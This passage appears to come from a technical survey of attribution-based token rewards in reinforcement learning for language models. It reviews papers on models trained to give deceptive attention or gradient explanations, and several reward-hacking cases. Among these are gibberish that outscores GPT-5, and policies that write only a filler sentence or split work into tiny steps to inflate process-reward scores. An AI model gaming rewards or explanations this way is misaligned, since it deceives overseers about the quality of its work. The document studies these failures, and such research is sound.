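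Adding the attention reward to the mask raised accuracy on the benchmark from 74.9 to 77.7 percent. The full method raised the share of reasoning steps consistent with the source text, after a deduction for unsupported claims, from 77.6 percent in the original model to 83.5 percent. But the ablation results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether the attention reward itself made the model read images more faithfully.

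Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, decided against rewarding larger amounts of attention, on the grounds that more attention isn't necessarily better for the task. They use a reference instead. A frozen copy of the policy, renewed at every update, processes the correct answer while looking at the image, and its attention over the image becomes the reference. For each token of a sampled answer, VAttnPO measures how similar the attention is to this reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the average similarity over the answer. It then weights the differences by position and scales down either the positive or the negative ones so that the corrections d add up to zero. The new advantage is

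new A_t = A + α d_t,

where α sets the strength of the correction. The mean advantage of the answer stays the same.

Because VAttnPO adds its correction instead of multiplying by it, it can still change token probabilities when the advantage A is zero. Suppose two answers are equally correct, and each contains one token that the policy always writes, with a similarity of 0.7. The other token is either X, with a similarity of 0.8, or Y, with 0.6. Ignoring the position weights, X is 0.05 above its answer's average and Y is 0.05 below. The shared token gets the opposite corrections, but they have no effect because the policy always writes it. Training therefore makes X more likely and Y less likely, even though both answers earned the same total reward.

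The choice of reference matters. Zheng and colleagues report that their method averaged 73.50 over six image benchmarks, compared with 70.97 for GRPO. When they took the reference from an incorrect answer, the average fell to 68.92, below the 69.84 of the model before training. So rewarding the wrong attention pattern made the model worse, even though the corrections added up to zero.

The table summarizes what each design does when the answers to a prompt are equally good.

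| Design | What the policy's internals determine | Do they still push when scores are equal? |
|---|---|---|
| CSCR | The size of each token's advantage | No |
| GRIT's mask | Which tokens of a correct answer count | No |
| ABC-D | How the score is divided among tokens | Yes, through the reward-to-go |
| VAttnPO | A correction that adds up to zero | Yes, toward tokens with attention close to the reference |
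| GRIT's attention reward | Extra reward for a correct answer | Yes, toward answers with more focused attention on the image |

### Training a network to give a chosen explanation

If a reward paid for changing the attribution of the same text, a network could probably learn to do it. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained image classifiers further with a combined objective:

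loss = classification error + λ × (distance from the desired explanation).

The experiments covered three networks and several gradient-based explanation methods. One goal was to lower the importance scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. With Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, this succeeded on 96.0 to 99.9 percent of 10,000 test images, depending on the network, while accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Across all the manipulations, accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. The manipulations also worked on images the networks had not seen in training, unlike attacks that require a separate change for each input.

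Heo and colleagues then checked whether a manipulated network had changed how it classified images. They disturbed pixels in the order of importance given by the original explanation, and the original and manipulated networks reacted almost identically. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the new explanation had less effect than disturbing them at random. So the network still relied on much the same pixels, and the new explanation was wrong. More ambitious changes were harder. Swapping the explanations for an elephant and a fire truck worked well in one network but almost never in another. Fooling SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 points.

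Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did something similar with attention in text models. They chose a set of words that the model needed for its task, such as "he" and "she", and added the penalty

−λ log(1 − total attention on those words).

The table gives their results for BERT with λ = 0.1 and the penalty applied to the average over attention heads. The last column gives the accuracy when the model never saw the words.

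| Task | Attention on the words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 80.8% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment of a review with an unrelated sentence added | 59.0% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |

BERT clearly still used the words, although it gave them almost no attention. Pruthi and colleagues found that the other networks got around the penalty in two ways. A recurrent network copied information from the penalized words into the representations of neighboring words before the attention step. A simpler network, which could not do this, enlarged the numbers representing the penalized words to make up for their small attention weights. The manipulation lowered accuracy in some cases, including the sentiment task,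 where the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent.

Gradients can be manipulated in language models too. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a model with a second network that dominates its gradients but does not affect its predictions. The second network can direct the gradients toward words such as "the" and "of". The manipulation worked for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

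The same freedom can also be used to improve explanations. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) trained image classifiers whose output doesn't change when irrelevant parts of an image, such as the sky behind a camel, are removed. Their method alternates between finding the smallest part of an image that preserves the output and training the model to give the same output when the rest is missing. Another loss term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's. They prove that, under idealized conditions, removal-based attribution can recover the relevant parts only if the model has this robustness. Two models with nearly the same predictions can therefore have attributions of very different quality, depending on how they were trained.

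### Whether attention explains anything

These experiments are part of a longer dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued that it does not, partly because they could replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. Pruthi and colleagues object that this is unsurprising given how many weights are possible, and that the model would never have produced the substitutes itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who defended attention as a possible explanation, trained a second model to predict well with attention as different as possible from the first model's. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students both their own manipulated attention and Wiegreffe and Pinter's. Neither led the students to suspect that gender had influenced the predictions, but the students found Wiegreffe and Pinter's version far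 less credible because it often put nearly all the weight on one uninformative token.

When attention is used as a reward, whether it remains informative once training rewards it matters more than whether it is an explanation in general. Zheng and colleagues accept that attention isn't a causal explanation, but they found that it carried information: hiding tokens with high attention to the relevant image regions lowered the probability of the original answer more than hiding other tokens at similar positions. This is compatible with the results of Pruthi and colleagues, whose models were trained with a penalty that encouraged attention to diverge from the information they used.

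### What reinforcement learning selects for

Heo and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues optimized the explanation directly, by calculating how each weight in the network should change to produce the attribution they wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not do this. If the reward r depends on both the text y and the policy's weights θ, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

E[ r(y, θ) ∇ log π(y) ] + E[ ∇ r(y, θ) ].

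The first part makes well-rewarded text more likely. The second changes the weights so that the same text receives a higher reward, as the deception experiments did. PPO and GRPO use only the first part, because they treat the reward of a sampled answer as a fixed number. The formulas for CSCR and VAttnPO also explicitly block gradients through the attribution.

This greatly limits the danger. All the answers sampled for a prompt come from the same weights, so their attention differs only because their text differs. Training can teach the policy which words tend to produce the rewarded attention, but it cannot compare two ways of processing the same words. If an update doubled the attention mass in every answer, GRIT's normalized score z would not change. The weights do change as a by-product of learning new text, and the attribution may drift with them, but the reward does not select for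 that drift. Adding an attention target to the loss and training through it would create the same incentive as in the deception experiments.

The policy can still exploit GRIT's attention reward through its text. GRIT averages attention over the whole answer, so leaving out steps that do not need the image raises the average. As an invented example, suppose an answer has 60 tokens that describe a chart, with an attention mass of 0.30 each, and 40 tokens of arithmetic with 0.10 each, for a mean of 0.22. If the policy drops half the arithmetic, the mean rises to 0.25, although the policy has not read the chart any better. As long as the final answer stays correct and the entropy does not rise much, training favors the shorter calculation. Repeating figures from the chart would have a similar effect. Cho and colleagues report no such behavior, but they measured the link between attention and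 misreading before this training, when the model had not yet been rewarded for its attention.

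## What training runs with attribution-based rewards have shown

The attacks and invented examples so far show how a policy could game an attribution. The evidence on whether any policy has done so comes from training runs that researchers designed to test whether dividing the score improves training. In these runs, one sign of gaming would be the reward model's score rising faster than the quality of the answers. The researchers measured quality with judges that played no part in training, usually another language model that picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Ordinary reward hacking also makes the score rise faster than quality, so this sign alone would not show which kind of gaming had occurred.

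### Attention and Shapley rewards

Chan and colleagues tested ABC, which divides the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention to each, on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue. In the dialogue runs, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered requests for help and a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The average reward during training was 5.78 with a single score at the end, 6.44 with the score spread evenly over all tokens, and 6.55 with ABC. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of varied instructions, the benchmark's judge preferred ABC's answers to those from ordinary training 69.3 percent of the time, give or take 1.6 points. Spreading the score evenly produced most of the gain in reward, but Chan and colleagues did not have the judge compare it with ABC, so we can't tell how much of the preference is due to attribution.

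*SCAR*, which uses Shapley values, repeated the dialogue task with the same models. It also trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts. The average test reward for summarization was 1.60 with a single score, 1.68 with even spreading, 2.85 with ABC and 4.35 with Shapley values. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 1,000 summaries, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the dialogue answers.

The table compares the judge's choices with the preferences that the average rewards predict, using the reward model's own formula, σ(r₁ − r₂).

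| Comparison | Average rewards | Predicted preference for the first | Judge's preference for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: ABC and single score | 6.55, 5.78 | 68% | 69.3% |
| Dialogue: *SCAR* and single score | 7.31, 6.93 | 59% | 56.3% |
| Summaries: *SCAR* and ABC | 4.35, 2.85 | 82% | 60.3% |
| Summaries: *SCAR* and single score | 4.35, 1.60 | 94% | 61.2% |

In dialogue, reward and judged quality rose about equally. In summarization, reward rose much more than judged quality. Part of that gap may come from using averages, since one extremely high score can raise the average a lot but wins only one comparison. The last two rows give a stronger hint that reward outpaced quality. ABC's summaries scored 1.25 points higher than ordinary ones, yet the judge preferred the Shapley summaries to both about equally often. If the judge's preferences follow the same formula, it would prefer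 ABC's summaries to ordinary ones only about 51 percent of the time, compared with the 78 percent predicted from the rewards.

This looks more like ordinary reward hacking than attribution gaming. The scores in the table are sequence-level, and moving credit between the tokens of a summary does not change them. The reward model agreed with people on only about 74 percent of held-out comparisons, so the policy had many mistakes to exploit. Token rewards may have helped it find them sooner. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that a method that optimizes the reward better could also worsen overfitting to the reward model. They saw no more overfitting with ABC than with ordinary training, but they write that they have not explored the question fully.

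Both papers also plot reward against the policy's distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. In film reviews, policies trained with ABC or Shapley rewards reached higher reward than those trained with a single score at similar distances. *SCAR* takes this as evidence that the improvements are genuine. But the same sentiment classifier supplied both the training reward and the plotted reward, so the plot cannot show whether the reviews deserved their scores.

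In the film-review experiments, Chan and colleagues also varied β, the share of the score that ABC splits among tokens according to attention, from 0 to 1, with ten runs at each value. The average reward rose steadily with β and was highest around β = 1. With reward-to-go, a higher β gives the policy more incentive to draw credit away from earlier tokens, so if this incentive had a strong effect, the reward should eventually have fallen. It apparently did not in this task, although the policy was the small GPT-2 and the reviews were short.

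Small differences between such runs are not very reliable. Chan and colleagues found that spreading the reward evenly across tokens did better than a single score in dialogue, while *SCAR* found that it did worse, with a test reward of 6.17 against 6.93. The results may differ partly because Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over all of training, which favors methods that learn quickly. *SCAR* also had difficulty reproducing the earlier summarization results and switched to different code.

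### SHAP and LIME rewards

Koo and colleagues trained ten versions of the same 3-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, using a 1-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4 Turbo compared each version's AlpacaEval answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length. It also graded answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the ten versions. For the last two, Koo and colleagues searched for the best weights on the attributions.

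| Reward in training | Reward score | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Attention | 4.42 | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 4.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| LIME | 4.46 | 59.2% | 7.28 |
| SHAP and attention | 4.48 | 51.1% | 7.71 |
| SHAP and LIME | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |

The SHAP version has a higher reward but a lower win rate than the version with a single score, which is the expected sign of gaming. Adding attention raises the reward slightly and lowers the win rate further. But the SHAP version also has the best MT-Bench score of all ten versions, and combining SHAP with LIME gives both the highest reward and the highest win rate. If SHAP rewards encouraged gaming, taking half the attribution from LIME probably would not remove the problem, because LIME also masks tokens.

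The differences are also small. A reward gain of 0.11 predicts that people would prefer the new answer only 53 percent of the time. Koo and colleagues give no margins of error for these win rates. If the win rates are as uncertain as the AlpacaEval result for ABC, a drop of 3.8 points could easily be chance. Across all ten versions, the correlation between reward score and win rate is −0.02, so the reward score is almost useless for predicting which version the judge prefers.

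On the helpfulness data that Chan and colleagues also used, the correlation is 0.56 and the SHAP result is reversed. SHAP and LIME scored 5.91 and 5.86, slightly below the 5.94 for ordinary training, but their win rates were 54.0 and 54.4 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for ordinary training. Koo and colleagues conclude from this that explanation-based rewards avoid overfitting to the reward model. The UltraFeedback results neither support that as a general claim nor establish the opposite.

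### Mathematics with checkable answers

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so a policy cannot raise its measured accuracy by pleasing a judge. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* compares GRPO with and without P2T, the paper's gradient-based attribution of a PRM's scores, by average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
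|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning at length | 63.3% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly | 40.0% | 47.8% | 53.0% |

For the first model, the conference version of the paper separates the effect of the PRM from that of the attribution. P2T added 5.8 points, of which 2.6 came from the PRM's undivided score and 3.2 from the attribution. The choice of PRM mattered about as much as the attribution. With two other PRMs, P2T reached 52.4 and 50.0 percent, the latter slightly below the result with the first PRM's undivided score.

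If the policy had mainly learned to attract credit, its accuracy would have fallen or at least stopped improving. But accuracy could rise even if the policy learned a useless habit, such as ending its reasoning steps early to collect more bonuses. The checker, which also supplied part of the reward, would not detect this habit because the final answer would still be correct.

The incentives the policy faced are also unclear. The October 2026 version computes the credit shares with a different formula from the conference version, and the two formulas reward different kinds of text. Yet both versions report identical accuracies for these models on the five problem sets they share, so one of the two descriptions probably doesn't match the runs.

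### Six ways to train the same model

Hu and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, testing their method DATC against three others and also running versions with deliberately faulty credit. They used Qwen3-14B-Base after brief training on example answers. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The settings were otherwise the same, including a penalty for very short and very long answers.

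GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from real users. The reward scores come from 256 separate prompts.

| Training method | Reward score | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after example answers | 3.75 | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% |
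| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| DATC, without direction | −4.02 | 1.5% | 1.2% |

P2T did about as well as GRPO. Its reward was 0.09 higher, and it scored one point lower on AlpacaEval and about one point higher on Arena-Hard. Differences this small are not a sign of gaming. All the methods in this comparison used the same reward model, so P2T had no additional source of information. The similar results therefore also suggest that P2T's gains in mathematics depended partly on the PRM, which gave the policy information that the answer checker could not.

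RED improved on the starting model but fell well short of GRPO in reward and judged quality. Under RED, later words cannot change the credit given to earlier ones, so its poor result shows that a way of dividing reward among tokens can be hard to game and still train badly. A likely reason is that the reward model scores unfinished answers inaccurately, which adds noise to every update, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

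DATC raised both the reward and the win rates. Seven people also compared four methods' answers to 120 new prompts without knowing which method had produced which. By majority or plurality, they chose DATC's answer for 78 prompts, GRPO's for 20, P2T's for 18 and RED's for 4. So at least in this setting, people agreed that DATC's answers were better. This matters because DATC uses the reward model's gradients to decide which tokens to push, which might make it more likely than the other methods to exploit that model's mistakes.

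#### Shuffled weights

In one ablation, Hu and colleagues randomly shuffled DATC's token weights within each answer, which kept the updates just as concentrated on a few tokens but gave the large weights to the wrong ones. Reward fell from 13.35 to 10.73 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.6 to 32.6 percent, so DATC's advantage depends on matching the weights to the right tokens.

Shuffling the weights gives every token an expected weight of one, so the average update is roughly the same as GRPO's, only noisier. The policy cannot attract a larger weight to a particular word. The shuffled version earned almost the same reward as GRPO (10.73 against 10.87), but its AlpacaEval win rate was 4.8 points lower. That drop is larger than the one Koo and colleagues found with SHAP, and attribution gaming cannot have caused it. Noisy training or chance can therefore produce a gap of this size.

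#### Weights without direction

The second ablation went much worse. DATC's credit for a token is the inner product of two gradients, one that would raise the score and one that would make the sampled token more likely. Hu and colleagues kept the sizes of both gradients but left out the cosine of the angle between them, which determines the sign. Without it, the credit measured how much a token mattered but not whether it helped or hurt.

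The formula suggests why this was so harmful. If the policy gives one word a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, the gradient that makes the sampled word more likely is nine times as large when the policy samples the less likely word. The cosine makes the credit positive for one of the two words and negative for the other. Without it, both get positive credit, and the unlikely word gets nine times as much even if it makes the answer worse.

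High-credit tokens get large weights in good answers and small weights in bad ones. When the weights reach their limits of four and one quarter, such a token gets a push of +4 in an answer with an advantage of +1, but only −0.25 in an answer with an advantage of −1. If the token appears equally often in both, training makes it much more likely, even though the pushes should cancel. Over many updates, this would favor unlikely words regardless of quality.

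The final reward of −4.02 was even lower than the −2.54 that the original model scored before training on any example answers. This was a training failure rather than gaming, because a policy games the reward only if it gains by changing the attribution. This policy's score collapsed, and because the weights average one in every answer, moving them between tokens could not increase the total. CSCR's ablations, which also weighted tokens by the wrong signal, collapsed in a similar way, so misplaced credit can ruin a policy that isn't exploiting anything.

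### Reward gains in other models

Hu and colleagues also compared DATC with GRPO on three other models. The gap between reward and judged quality was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the base model. DATC raised the reward from 4.55 to 11.80, but the AlpacaEval win rate only from 9.7 to 12.6 percent. On its own, this result looks like a policy exploiting its reward.

However, ordinary GRPO had a similarly small gain in win rate per point of reward in that model. The table shows the gain in AlpacaEval win rate, in points, per point of reward gained, first from the starting model to GRPO and then from GRPO to DATC. Reward models use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

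| Starting model | Win-rate points per point of reward: GRPO | DATC's further gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 1.07 |

If DATC's weights had opened a new way to exploit the reward, its further gains should have consistently improved quality less per unit of reward than GRPO's did. This clearly happened in only one model, the instruction-tuned Qwen, where DATC added just 0.68 to the reward and 0.9 points to the win rate. The ratio of these two gains is very uncertain, because the win rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across training runs. Win rates also tend to rise more slowly as a model improves, because fewer comparisons remain to be won.

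Language-model judges often favor longer answers, which can inflate raw win rates like those Hu and colleagues report. This bias cannot explain DATC's gains near the end of training, when its answers were shorter than GRPO's for both base models. With Llama, they averaged 498 tokens against GRPO's 605.

### What the runs cannot rule out

We found no published study that directly tests for attribution gaming. *S2T-RLHF* addresses a related problem. It argues that dividing a preference score too finely can amplify noise and spread the reward model's local errors through training. This could make training unstable even if the policy never learns to influence how the score is divided.

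Checking for a gap between reward and quality would also miss some attribution gaming. In the earlier two-token example, training on the reward-to-go lowered the average score, so reward and judged quality would both fall without a gap opening between them. In a real run, faster learning elsewhere could hide such a loss. For example, ABC might beat ordinary training by 0.77 points when it would have gained 0.9 without the bias, and the published averages would not reveal the difference.

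Researchers would have to track the credit shares during training to detect this. The results for ABC, SCAR and DATC do not include these measurements. Koo and colleagues plot the average division of the score in each of the 25 short trials they used to choose their weights. But they changed the weights from trial to trial, so the plot does not separate the effect of the new weights from any change in the policy's writing.

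ABC, *SCAR* and the SHAP and LIME rewards give a policy the clearest incentive to shift credit, because PPO trains on their rewards-to-go. Hu and colleagues' detailed comparison doesn't include any of them. DATC keeps GRPO's comparison of whole answers, so its good results are weak evidence about the PPO methods.

Some of the experiments also limited the easiest exploit, changing when the answer ends. *SCAR* kept its film reviews between 16 and 24 tokens and capped its summaries at 53, so its policies could gain little extra credit by adding words at the end. Dialogue answers could run to 256 tokens, but the paper does not report whether they became longer.

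Finally, the runs were short. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, each policy wrote 16,000 answers over 250 updates. That was enough training for the faulty weights to ruin the policy, because they distorted every update in the same way. A habit that moves a few percent of the credit in some answers would produce a much weaker signal, and the policy might need far more training to learn it.

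## Reward hacking under dense rewards and under sequence-level scores

The runs with attribution-based rewards showed signs of ordinary reward hacking but no clear attribution gaming. Policies have hacked other rewards much more obviously, including both single scores for whole answers and dense rewards, which also score individual steps or turns.

A case resembles attribution gaming only if the policy would still gain from choosing one answer over another when both have the same total reward. Otherwise, the policy gains by exploiting a flawed score to raise its total reward.

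### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The most extreme case involves a single score per answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward models rate highly. Their method, TOMPA, trains a language model with GRPO but uses a fixed table to replace each token with another, so a fluent answer becomes a jumble before the reward model scores it. The table is either a random permutation of the vocabulary or the mapping that results when the reward model's tokenizer decodes token numbers from a different tokenizer.

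The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows its scores for each attack's responses to 100 test prompts, with eight responses per prompt.

| Text | Average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched tokenizers | 33.64 | 97.6% |
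| TOMPA, random permutation | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The permutation attack outscored GPT-5 by 26 points on average. Under the standard preference formula, that gap means people would choose GPT-5's answer less than once in 100 billion comparisons.

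Random tokens scored badly, and the permuted text averaged −18.15 before training, so strangeness alone does not earn a high score. Reinforcement learning had to find particular patterns, and it did so using only the scores, without access to the reward model's weights or gradients. The attacks also worked on a second reward model, built on Qwen.

This hack works entirely by raising the total score, so dividing the score among tokens would not prevent it, because the shares would still add up to the inflated total. In the version with mismatched tokenizers, Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened responses. The average score was about 7 after 1,792 tokens but rose above 30 at the full 2,048. RED, which rewards each token with the change in the running score, would therefore give roughly 23 points or more to the last 256 tokens. RED would correctly assign the increase to the text that fooled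 the reward model, and training would then reinforce that text.

An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce such text. Without the substitution table, a policy starts from fluent answers and would almost never sample these patterns. TOMPA also omits the KL penalty, which would lower the score of gibberish by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight β. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish answer a probability of one in 1,000, and the trained policy writes that answer almost every time. The KL divergence is then about 14,000. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 141 points, far more than the 26 points gained. With β = 0.001, a common setting in the mathematics runs below, the penalty is only 14 points, so the gibberish would still increase the total reward.

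### Step judgments combined into one score

A PRM scores each step, but developers often combine the scores into one number. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack*, where they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with only a PRM for reward. One PRM, from the Skywork family, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used its score for the last step. The other, from the Qwen family, looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

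With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, and a rephrasing test suggests that part of the reward gain came from style. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the PRM to penalize.

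AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so low accuracy alone does not show that training harmed the policy. The policy rarely wrote a correct solution that could be rewarded, so it had little to learn except how to raise its PRM scores. A stronger policy or easier problems might have delayed the hacking. Still, rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 are clearly wrong for these answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the PRMs directly. They used gradients to find 100 tokens that, when added to eight flawed solutions, raised the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average score of eight solutions to problems from 2025, which were not used in the search, from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". This PRM uses the last step's score as the score for the whole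 answer, so text added at the end can override everything before it.

Larger PRMs resisted this attack much better. At best, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen PRM's score fell. The Qwen PRM resisted the attack best but failed fastest in training. This is probably because the attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, where a bad step kept the minimum step score low, whereas the policy could omit the solution. Resistance to attacks that only add text is therefore weak evidence that a policy won't find other exploits.

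Another test may explain why the empty sentence worked. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and kept only the solution, the Qwen PRM's score fell by just 0.07 on average, and the larger Skywork PRM's by 0.20. Scores that depend so little on the question are a poor measure of progress toward answering it.

Although the judgments are about individual steps, both hacks work by raising the total score of the whole answer. Like TOMPA, they depend on gaining additional reward, and they would disappear if the empty sentence and a real attempt received the same total score.

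### Summing the rewards of steps

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied what happens when each step keeps its own reward and training uses the sum of the rewards still to come. They illustrate the problem this can cause with a nine-step wrong answer from a training run. The first three steps only planned the work and earned rewards of about 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six attempted the calculation, and four of them received negative rewards.

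The reward-to-go was 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for every step after them. One correct solution step earned 0.90 but had a reward-to-go of −0.17, because mistakes followed it. Training on these numbers makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. If the policy had stopped after the third step, it would have earned a total reward of 2.71 instead of 2.54. Policies trained on reward sums like these learned to plan without solving anything.

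This incentive depends on the planning steps adding to the total reward. Suppose the planning rewards stay the same, but the last step of every answer receives whatever reward brings the total to zero, which is the score for an answer that does not solve the problem. After planning, the policy's reward-to-go is then −2.71 whether it stops or continues to a wrong result, so it has no reason to stop.

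The remedy that Cheng and colleagues propose, called PURE, trains on the worst step instead of the sum. It replaces each step reward r_i with

new r_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ over all steps j of exp(−r_j / T).

The weights add up to one, and a lower reward gets a larger weight. When the temperature T is close to zero, the worst step keeps its whole reward and the other rewards shrink to almost nothing. The total is then roughly the lowest step reward, and adding good steps no longer raises it. In the nine-step example, every step now has a negative reward-to-go, and training pushes hardest against the first wrong step.

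With sums, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the minimum, training remained stable until step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it scores such a step without any information about whether a solution follows.

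Taking the minimum therefore removed the reward for extra planning, but the policy could still exploit the PRM's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found that it helped to have a program check the final answer for a tenth of the training problems. The run then stayed as stable as one that relied on checked answers throughout.

PURE also has a weakness that resembles attribution gaming, although it is not among the hacks that Cheng and colleagues describe. Suppose the first of two steps earns 0.2, and the policy can follow it with a good step worth 0.9 or a mediocre one worth 0.1. With T = 0.1, the value used in their experiments, the rewards are:

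| Second step | Total for the answer | Reward-to-go at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Mediocre, 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.073 |

The mediocre step lowers the total but becomes the new worst step, so most of the weight moves from the first step to it. Training on the reward-to-go therefore favors the mediocre step. The effect is small, and it reverses when step rewards are negative, so training still discourages steps that the PRM scores as wrong.

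### More steps and more critiques

A reward can also depend on how many pieces the policy produces. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained PRMs that judge every step as correct or incorrect and then give a verdict on the whole solution. They tried several ways of using these judgments to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. One formula gives an answer with n steps, k of them judged correct, the reward

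0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The policy learned to break its work into tiny steps. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it needed 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, with separate steps for remarks such as what the notation means.

Splitting correct work into more steps makes each error count for less. If the PRM marks one step wrong but still gives a favorable verdict, the reward is 0.979 with 19 steps and 0.990 with 39. The difference is tiny, but as with GRIT's attention reward, GRPO can turn it into a full-sized advantage when the answers are otherwise equal. The policy gains only because the total score rises, so this formula would give it no reason to add steps if the totals were equal.

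Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, when training reward models that write critiques. Their models compare two answers, explain what is wrong with them and pick the better one. A correct choice earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the explanation is similar enough to a human critique. Similarity can be measured by recall, the fraction of the human's criticisms that the model also makes. Recall tended to cause reward hacking, because it never falls when a model adds or repeats criticisms.

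Wang and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the fraction of the model's points that match the human's. Suppose a person makes two points. A model that lists ten, including both, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.33, below the bonus threshold of 0.5. A model that makes both points and one other has an F1 of 0.8. As with the extra steps, the hack depends on earning additional reward, so changing the score removes the incentive.

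### Gains when the totals are equal

Two cases come much closer to attribution gaming because the policy benefits even when the total reward stays the same. One is Global Step-Reward, another formula that Rahman and colleagues tested. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each incorrect one −1/K, so a fully correct solution earns 1 in total, however many steps it has. The method subtracts the mean reward of all steps in the group from each step's reward, divides by their standard deviation, and sums the results from each step to the end of the solution.

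Suppose the group contains one correct solution written as a single step and another written as four:

| Solution | Step rewards | Total | Advantage at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| Four steps | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 |

The mean over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The formula subtracts this mean once for the one-step solution and up to four times for the other. It blends these step advantages with those from the final verdict, at a weight of 0.2. Since both solutions have the same verdict, only their step advantages differ, and training favors writing everything as one step.

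The policy learned to put whole solutions into a single step when no penalty prevented it. New reward may also have contributed. The PRM still tried to split the single step into parts and typically marked the first part correct, so even a solution with later mistakes could earn a perfect step reward.

Cheng and colleagues found the same behavior in an early version of PURE, which subtracted the average step reward of the other answers at every step. They point out that when two answers have equal total rewards, this baseline penalizes the one with more steps. Their policy eventually wrote one step with an excessive number of tokens. They fixed the problem by averaging over tokens instead, dividing by the maximum length.

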